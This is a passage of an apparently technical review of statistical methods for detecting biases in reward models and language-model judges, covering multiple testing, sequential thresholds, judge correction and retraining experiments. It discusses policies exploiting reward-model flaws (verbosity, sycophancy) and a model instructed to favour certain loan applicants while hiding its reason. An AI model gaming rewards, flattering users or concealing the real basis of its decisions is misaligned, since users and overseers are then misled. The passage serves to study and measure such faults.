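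Candidates can also come from existing preference data. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) studied the verdicts of three language model judges on 27,734 pairs of responses. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair, which gave 32 features. A language model described each feature from five examples, and 18 of the descriptions proved accurate on further examples. All three judges tended to favour responses about concrete structures and measurable processes over responses that embraced uncertainty, while people tended to have the opposite preference.

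These results are correlations, because nobody edited the responses. Wedgwood and colleagues use a regression that adjusts for length and the other features, but the features leave out much of what drives the verdicts. The features predicted the verdicts with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while less interpretable features from a network trained on the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84. The further examples tested only whether the descriptions fit the features. A preference for concrete answers is therefore a good candidate for a test with edits, but not yet a confirmed bias.

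### The luckiest of 300 candidates

A search picks candidates because they scored well, and some of them scored well by luck. Suppose that 300 candidates have no effect on the reward, and that the search measures each with a standard error of 0.14, as in the earlier example with eight pairs. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 300 results will on average be about 2.9 standard errors above zero:

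2.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0.4

The best candidate therefore appears to add 0.4 points to the reward, with a p-value of about 0.002. The ten best candidates appear to add about 0.3 points on average, but on new prompts all ten would average zero.

A Bonferroni correction for only ten tests on the same data would not help. Each candidate would need a p-value below 0.005. If the 300 tests are independent, the chance that at least one worthless candidate gets below that level is 78 per cent, although the researcher believes it is at most 5 per cent. Correcting for all 300 would keep the chance to at most 5 per cent, but it would make weak biases harder to confirm.

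The search by Wang and colleagues used batches small enough for selection to inflate the results noticeably. Judging by the final test, the effect of triple spacing varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With one response to each of 32 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.43, and the best of 320 candidates with no real effect and the same scatter would appear to add about 1.2 points. Triple spacing added only 0.41 points during the search, so it did not stand out from the noise. On the test prompts, it added 1.27 points with the same rewriter. Selection inflates results on average, but a real bias can still show a smaller effect in the search than in the test by chance.

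### Why new prompts shorten the count

The held-out prompts had no influence on which candidates reached validation. A finalist that isn't a real bias is therefore no more likely to pass than a non-bias chosen at random, so a Bonferroni correction for the finalists alone still limits the chance of any false positive. This holds however many candidates the search tried.

With ten finalists, the threshold is 0.005, compared with 0.00016 for all 320 candidates. The researcher can choose the finalists by any method, including by hand, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the held-out results.

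Wang and colleagues use this freedom by splitting the prompts into three sets: one for the search, one for validation and one for the final test. After validation, they read the remaining candidates, removed duplicates and discarded those that people would not mind. They then committed to testing the remaining 17 on the third set, so the final correction had to count only those 17. If they had reported the validation p-values instead, filtering the candidates this way would have been questionable.

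### What can leak from the search into the test

The guarantee no longer holds if a researcher rewords a failed candidate and tries it again on the same held-out prompts. The results on those prompts influenced the new wording, so the prompts have become part of the search. Lai and colleagues face this problem in their search for biases in language model judges, which starts from seven known biases and checks new candidates on JudgeBench in every round. If the biases accepted in one round guide the proposals in the next, JudgeBench is no longer independent of the later candidates.

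Reusing responses from the search is a less obvious way to contaminate the test. An edit might change the reward because of something peculiar to the response, and it would do so again if that response appeared in the test, so new edits of the same responses don't provide independent evidence. New responses to the same prompts are better, but the effect may also depend on something in the prompt.

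Even new prompts can be too similar to the old ones. Wang and colleagues generate several prompts from each invented scenario, so a random split could put prompts about the same scenario in both the search and the test. Suppose an attribute has no effect on average, but its effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the search uses 20 scenarios and considers 300 such attributes, the largest average effect in those scenarios will be about 0.5 points. Testing that attribute on a thousand more prompts about the same scenarios would give about the same result, even though its average effect across all scenarios is zero. Putting all the prompts from each scenario in either the search or the test avoids this.

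If the search and the test share a rewriter, a candidate that passed the search by luck can also pass the test for the same reason. Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini during the search to save money. A candidate could survive because GPT-5-mini made some other change that raised the reward, and it would probably make the same change on new prompts. This selection may help explain why GPT-5-mini's edits usually had the largest effect in the final test.

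Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were not used in the search, so their edits give a cleaner check, although they did count towards validation. Judging by the 95 per cent intervals, seven of the ten confirmed biases raise the reward and lower the judge win rate below one half with both rewriters. The other three are the checklist for reporting misconduct, the advice to document evidence and the description of mistakes that get people caught, and for these Grok's edits had no clear effect on the reward. These three would not have been confirmed if the test had used only the two rewriters left out of the search.

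### Testing every candidate in stages

A search can also avoid selection effects by proposing candidates without using any results. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, an ICML paper on seven language models that decide whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. The paper looks for biases that influence these decisions but that the models rarely mention as a reason in their written reasoning.

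For each task, Arcuschin and colleagues have OpenAI's o3 read 30 applications, three from each of ten groups of similar applications, and propose concepts that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or a formal tone. Another model then writes two versions of each application, one that promotes the concept and one that removes or reverses it. The researchers test each concept on 766 to 2,500 applications.

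They describe the 30 applications as clearly separate from the tests, but some of the loan tests used all 2,500 applications in the data set, which must include those 30. The overlap does little harm, because the model that proposes the concepts never receives any decisions and so can't favour concepts that did well on those applications. The Bonferroni correction counts every concept that enters testing for a given model and task. The guarantee comes from counting them all, and holding out the 30 applications would hardly change it.

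A decision is either yes or no, so the study uses *McNemar's test* instead of a t-test. The test ignores every pair in which the model makes the same decision about both versions. Let b be the number of pairs in which it accepts only the version with the concept, and c the number in which it accepts only the version without it. If the concept has no effect, each changed decision is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For large samples, the test statistic is

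z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often when the application described the applicant as belonging to an ethnic minority. The study used 1,490 pairs and reports a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹³. These figures imply that the decision differed in roughly 150 pairs, about 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 against. The same calculation would also work for a reference judge's verdicts on counterfactual pairs, with ties left out.

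Testing every concept on every application would take a lot of compute, so Arcuschin and colleagues start with about 200 applications and add more in stages. Checking the results at each stage creates another multiple-testing problem. If a researcher checks five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, a candidate with no real effect has about a 14 per cent chance of passing.

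*O'Brien–Fleming thresholds*, which come from clinical trials, prevent this by demanding very strong evidence early on. The study uses the formula

threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z* / √t))

where t is the share of the available data used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z* is the cut-off that would apply to a single test on all the data. With 50 concepts, the corrected significance level is 0.001 and z* is 3.29.

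| Share of the data used | z needed to stop | p-value needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 6.58 | 0.00000000005 |
| One half | 4.65 | 0.000003 |
| All | 3.29 | 0.001 |

Strictly, the last threshold should be slightly lower, because the earlier checks have used some of the permitted error. In this example, the total chance of a false result for one concept is at most 0.001003, so the excess is tiny.

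The procedure also drops concepts that have little chance of reaching significance. Once a concept has changed at least 25 decisions, a simulation estimates that chance, assuming the effect stays the same, and the procedure drops the concept if the chance is below 1 per cent. It dropped one concept, listing pronouns after the applicant's name, when the estimated chance was zero. At that point, the concept had changed the acceptance rate by 1.6 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.059. Dropping a concept can't create a false confirmation as long as it still counts in the correction for multiple testing, as it does here.

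Stopping early reduced the number of pairs per concept by about 40 per cent. The total cost fell by only about a third, from an estimated $7,500 to $5,000, because preparing the edits also costs money. The same approach would work for a reward model, with a paired t-test at each stage instead of McNemar's test.

### Fifty-two detected biases

Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 detected biases across the three tasks and seven models, but many are versions of the same bias. In the hiring task, gender appears as six separate concepts, with edits that swap pronouns, change first names, or add words such as "male" before a job title. Deduplication removed only three of the 260 hiring concepts, compared with 65 of 256 for loans.

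The hiring results contain 23 detections, but only 11 remain after merging all the gender concepts and all the race concepts within each model. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each go from six detected biases to two, one about gender and one about race. Arcuschin and colleagues keep the concepts separate because they may capture different aspects of a bias. That is reasonable for studying how a model detects gender, but it makes the total of 52 a poor measure of how many biases the models have.

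The confidence intervals look more worrying. Only 35 of the 52 detected biases (67 per cent) have 95 per cent intervals that exclude zero, even though all 52 passed a test far stricter than the usual 5 per cent level. For example, GPT-4.1 approved loans for women 1.7 percentage points more often. This difference is reported as significant, but its interval runs from −0.9 to +4.2 points.

The explanation is in the appendix. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two acceptance rates as if they came from separate groups of applicants. McNemar's test uses the fact that both versions describe the same applicant. Leaving aside a small adjustment in the Agresti–Caffo method, the two standard errors are

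separate groups: √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

matched pairs: √([(b + c)/n − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and n is the number of pairs. The first formula includes all the variation between strong and weak applications, which cancels out within a pair. For Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority applicants, the published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points. An interval for matched pairs would run from about 4.4 to 7.6, less than half as wide.

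With matched intervals, nearly all of the 52 should exclude zero. The 67 per cent figure mainly reflects an interval method that doesn't fit the design, though Arcuschin and colleagues offer it as evidence that most of the detected biases are not just noise.

Their claim that the effect sizes are lower bounds is harder to accept. They argue that strict thresholds suppress borderline detections. The study probably does miss some biases for this reason, but strict thresholds also make the effects that pass look too large on average, as does stopping early. They estimate that a typical test can reliably detect effects of about 4 to 5 percentage points, while the median reported effect is 3.1. That estimate assumes that the decision changes in 20 per cent of pairs, the top of the range they observed, so the exaggeration may be modest. Retesting the detected biases on new applications would measure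 the exaggeration.

### What the search misses

Even a perfect test can only confirm a bias that someone has proposed. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model to find out when their search would propose the right candidate. They chose three attributes that a pattern match can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers and using lists. One copy of the reward model added points to responses with the attribute, and a second copy, standing in for the judge, deducted the same number. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a reward.

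The language model proposed the planted attribute most often when many of the sampled responses had it and many did not. It usually missed the attribute when nearly all or nearly none had it, because the responses then differed little in that respect. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

This would be a serious limitation if the search stopped at the first proposals, since five of the 17 finalists appeared in none of the unedited responses. The search probably found many of the rare finalists by varying earlier candidates.

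The language model proposed the planted opening even when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues infer that it doesn't strictly propose attributes that separate high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. It may suggest whatever is noticeable in the text, and an affirmative opening is noticeable whether or not the reward model favours it. If so, this tendency helps the search find weak biases but also produces many worthless candidates.

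The experiment did not measure how often confirmation gives the wrong answer, because every planted bias was real and the experiment ended with the proposals, before any edits or significance tests. Even a proposal step with perfect recall could send mostly worthless candidates to validation.

Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases and then ran their whole procedure. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and either hide or state the reason. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. But they took the planted concepts from an earlier run of their search, so the result doesn't show whether the search would find an unfamiliar bias. It also doesn't show how often a concept with no effect passes the test.

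Repeating the search gives a rough idea of what a single run misses. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, Arcuschin and colleagues found a gender bias every time, biases towards proficient English and a formal tone four times, and a bias towards ethnic minorities twice. No two runs gave contradictory results. Most single audits will miss a bias that turns up in only two runs out of five.

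Measuring how often the method confirms false candidates would require candidates known not to be real biases. One option is to build an artificial reward model whose score depends only on a few planted features, then run the full search and test on it. Any confirmed candidate unrelated to those features would be a false confirmation, whether caused by chance or a confounded edit. This would take many runs, because even 60 without a false confirmation would show only that the error rate per run is probably below 5 per cent.

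## Whether a confirmed preference is a fault and whether it affects training

Even a test with no false positives would show only what the reward model prefers. People may like the attribute too, in which case the preference is not a fault. And if a language model never produces the attribute during training, a high reward for it does no harm. Researchers therefore need some reference for what people want before calling a preference a fault, and evidence about training before claiming that it matters.

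### A strong language model as the reference judge

The main reason to use a language model as the judge is scale. The final test by Wang and colleagues required nearly 13,000 verdicts, covering 17 finalists with about 250 prompts each and three rewriters. They expect the choice of judge to matter little if the model is capable and broadly shares human values. This is easy to accept for obvious defects such as triple spacing.

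The manual review after validation can catch cases where the judge wrongly flagged a preference as a fault, but not cases where it wrongly accepted a bias, because accepted candidates never reach the reviewers.

A confirmed bias is, by definition, a disagreement between the reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is a fault only if Claude's judgment matches what people want. Wang and colleagues point out that the same method can compare any two models and find attributes that one favors and the other disfavors, even if neither model is better.

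Whether a confirmed preference is a fault can be debatable. For example, one finalist was advice that conspiracy believers see a mental health professional if they are distressed. It passed validation, which means the judge significantly disfavoured it, and the manual review kept it on the list.

In the printed examples, the judge's view looks reasonable. One user wants confirmation that contrails are a cover for population control, another that a shadow government stole an election, and a third that Tupac Shakur is hiding in Cuba. None mentions distress, so the advice is irrelevant and could seem to suggest that the user is ill. But for a user who can't sleep for fear of being watched, the same advice might be the most useful part of the response.

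The possible fault is therefore giving the advice regardless of need. A researcher could test this with matched prompts, half of which include a sign of distress. If adding the advice raises the reward equally in both halves, but people want the advice only for the distressed users, the reward model is not accounting for the context. Training the reward model to penalise the advice everywhere would make it worse for people who need help. For this attribute, clinicians' verdicts would be more convincing than those of a language model or the researchers.

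For a similar reason, it is debatable whether the confirmed preference for bracketed explanations is a fault. In one sample pair, the user asks for a short answer and the brackets only clutter it, but a reader new to the subject might welcome them.

### When the judge and the reward model share a bias

A judge can also have the same bias as the reward model. For example, the language model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery much more than people did. With such a judge, a reward model's preference for flattery would not meet the second half of the definition and would go undetected. If only the judge is biased, it may mark down something harmless that the reward model favours, and that preference would be wrongly counted as a fault.

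Asking several judges doesn't necessarily help, since they may agree for the wrong reason. *VoirDire*, named after the questioning of prospective jurors, includes a theorem about this. It describes the judges' scores for a response as

x = uq + vc

Here x is the list of scores, q is the quality of the response and c is a nuisance such as its length. The list u gives how strongly each judge responds to q, and v gives how strongly each responds to c. In the theorem, q and c are independent and have equal variance, there is no noise, and u and v are perpendicular and of equal size. Under these conditions, it is impossible to tell from the scores which list belongs to quality, however many responses the judges score.

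Suppose two influences affect the scores of four judges. One raises all four scores, while the other raises the first two and lowers the other two. The first influence could be quality and the second length, or the reverse. Both cases produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so a researcher who trusts the consensus may be measuring length.

An edit that changes only the length can tell the two cases apart. Quality cancels when the researcher subtracts the scores before the edit from the scores after it:

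change in scores = v × change in length

The judges' consensus follows length if a longer version of the same answer raises all four scores, and quality if it raises two and lowers two.

Real judges are noisy, so *VoirDire* combines the changes from many edits to estimate the directions in which the judges' scores move most. It shrinks the scores along those directions, then weights the judges so that the combined score still distinguishes responses but depends less on the edits. It doesn't subtract the average change first, because a consistent rise after a harmless edit is itself a bias.

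The paper tests this method with panels of 11 or 20 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The method beat every other way of combining judges on 11 of the 12 data sets. It cut the average error on Yelp reviews by 26.8 per cent compared with the best alternative, but by only 2.5 to 4.9 per cent on the other five data sets with numerical scores. Accuracy rose most on RewardBench 2, from 60.5 to 65.8 per cent.

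The method still relies on someone deciding what counts as a nuisance. Its edits are supposed to leave quality unchanged, which is plausible for extra formatting but disputed for advice to see a mental health professional. Paired edits can show that a panel responds to this advice, but they can't show whether it should.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Researchers often compare an LLM judge with people on a small sample, report that the two agree well, and then run their statistics on the judge's verdicts alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that this practice produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is greatest when agreement is "almost perfect". When verdicts are yes-or-no and agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, the risk never disappears.

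Arawjo also demonstrates the problem using a real judge that had "substantial agreement" with people but produced a false finding that looked highly significant. The researchers in this scenario had taken sensible precautions, including a panel of judges, a held-out validation set and two human raters for a random subset.

A judge that agrees closely with people may be more likely to produce a false finding about an attribute, because its scores contain less noise to mask a small bias. In an invented example, people are indifferent to an attribute, but a judge scores responses that have it 0.1 points too low. If the judge's score differences otherwise vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2, a test on 250 pairs gives a t of about −8. With a standard deviation of 2, the judge agrees less well with people on individual responses, but t is about −0.8 and the test doesn't detect the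 bias.

The remedy is *prediction-powered inference*, which uses human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. For a judge win rate, the simplest version is

corrected rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled pairs + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

Suppose the judge prefers the response with the attribute in 30 per cent of 250 pairs. The standard error is about 3 points, so this would be overwhelming evidence that people dislike the attribute if the judge's preferences matched theirs. When people and the judge both assess another 50 pairs, the judge's rate is again 30 per cent, but the people's rate is 46 per cent. Adding this 16-point difference to the judge's original rate gives a corrected rate of 46 per cent. If the judge and the people disagreed on 12 of the 50 pairs, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 7 points, so there is no good evidence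 that people dislike the attribute.

How much the judge adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. If the judge's verdicts are plentiful and the researcher weights them well, they make n human labels worth about n / (1 − ρ²). Arawjo advises that a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By this formula, 50 labels would be worth about 83 at ρ² = 0.4 and 63 at ρ² = 0.2. Small samples also make the correction unstable, so the accompanying software, evalstats, gives no result with fewer than 15 human labels.

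Wang and colleagues could have applied this correction with modest effort. Labelling 50 pairs for each finalist would take 850 human verdicts, or 2,550 with three people per pair. These verdicts are hardly necessary for triple spacing. The case is less clear for the sentence claiming objectivity because its win rates were 0.36 to 0.41, so a judge bias of 10 to 15 percentage points could account for the whole effect.

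### Whether training would reach the bias

Some faults in a reward model may never affect a policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their biases may be far from anything a policy would write. The clearest example is triple spacing, which none of the unedited responses in their check had. They still think such biases are worth finding because it is hard to predict which ones optimisation will reach.

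The idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse shows why. In it, the spread of a rewarded attribute depends steeply on β, which measures how strongly training optimises for reward. Suppose that a policy uses triple spaces in one answer in a million, and that they always add 1.27 points to the reward. With β at 3, the share rises to about one in 22,000, which few users would notice, but with β at 10 it rises to about 25 per cent.

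Training can reinforce only answers that the policy produces, and best-of-N selects only among those answers. With 256 answers per prompt, a triple-spaced answer would appear for about one prompt in 4,000.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) changes the policy by making answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. An attribute can influence this comparison only if some answers in the group have it and others don't. The mental health suggestion appeared in 6 per cent of the unedited responses, so about 39 per cent of groups of eight would contain answers both with and without it. At a rate of one in a million, triple-spaced answers would appear in only one group in 125,000.

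How often an attribute appears in the policy's own answers is therefore a useful guide to which biases training is likely to amplify first. The guide is rough, because an attribute can become more common during training for other reasons.

### Known faults in current reward models

Fein and colleagues avoid the dispute over the judge by using questions with correct answers. A reward model that scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one is in error, whatever people think of hesitancy.

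All five reward models they tested made such mistakes. Every model scored a wrong response higher when the response stated its answer flatly than when it began by admitting uncertainty. When correct responses began by admitting uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models also showed sycophancy, a bias towards either longer or shorter answers, and a position bias, in which the reward depends on where an answer appears in a list of options, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent.

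Evidence from answer selection suggests that some of these faults do little harm. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones. They then used the models for best-of-N selection on school mathematics, with 64 answers per question. The average size of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

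Sycophancy was harder to repair because the same kind of correction couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The study did not examine how far policies learn any of these biases during training.

### Training with an edited reward model

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence by training policies on the original and edited versions of one reward model. They chose seven attributes in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

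Their edit changes only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies its internal representation of the response, h, by a list of weights, w. For each attribute, they estimate the direction C in which h varies with the attribute, and then reduce the weights along it:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Setting λ to 1 removes the linear correlation between the reward and their measure of the attribute. They choose λ so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by at most 2 percentage points, and they combine up to four edits. They learn the attributes partly from controlled rewrites. They reserve a separate feature for changes that all the rewrites share, so that they don't mistake a rewriter's habits for the attribute.

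The downstream tests used RM-Mistral-7B to guide two small policies, and Claude Sonnet 5 assessed the results. In best-of-N selection, the original and edited versions of the reward model chose from the same candidates. The edited version reduced the share of unnecessarily verbose responses by 6 to 15 percentage points, with similar or slightly higher quality.

The GRPO experiment trained each policy for 80 rounds and tested it on 100 new prompts. Quality is scored from 1 to 10.

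| Policy | Reward model used in training | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

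The result for Qwen3-4B is the clearest evidence that training exploits a reward model's preference. Training on the original reward model raised unnecessary verbosity by 21 percentage points but hardly changed quality. Training on the edited version, which differed only in the reward model's final weights, prevented most of that increase. Llama-3.2-3B became only 4 points more verbose with the original reward model, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts. The same reward model can therefore affect two policies quite differently.

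The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because it rests on a few responses. The edited reward model led to four fewer sycophantic responses per hundred for Qwen3-4B and eight fewer for Llama-3.2-3B. When Liu and colleagues applied the sycophancy edit alone to RM-Mistral-7B, its accuracy fell slightly on all three of their benchmarks. The reduction in sycophantic responses might come from one of the other edits or from chance.

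The size of the verbosity effect may not carry over to other reward models. Of the five that Liu and colleagues studied, RM-Mistral-7B was the least accurate on 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, scoring that response higher only 20 per cent of the time. Each result also comes from one training run, and people did not check the judge's assessments.

### Repairing biases found automatically

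*RewardExplainer* looks for biases that nobody named in advance. Its trained explainer proposed reasons for RM-Mistral-7B's preferences on 50 pairs of responses. The researchers tested these reasons with edits, merged similar ones, and identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished language, repetition of the user's context, and precise statements of uncertainty.

To repair a reward model, they rewrote the rejected responses in existing human preference data to include one of the suspect features, and left the preferred responses unchanged. Further training on these pairs teaches the reward model that the feature doesn't make a worse response better. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives each version's accuracy, in per cent, on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

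| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
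| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Extra training on ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71 per cent of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted data added another 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but less than half a point for Skywork, which was already the most resistant. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX but fell by 1.3 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork.

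These gains suggest that automatically found biases can guide a useful repair, but the experiment tested only the reward model. Liu and colleagues measure the effects on trained policies, but only for attributes they had named themselves. A direct test would train two policies from the same starting point, one with the original reward model and one with a version that repairs a single bias found by an automated search, and then count how often each policy produces the attribute. If the attribute were triple spacing, a few lines of code could count it.
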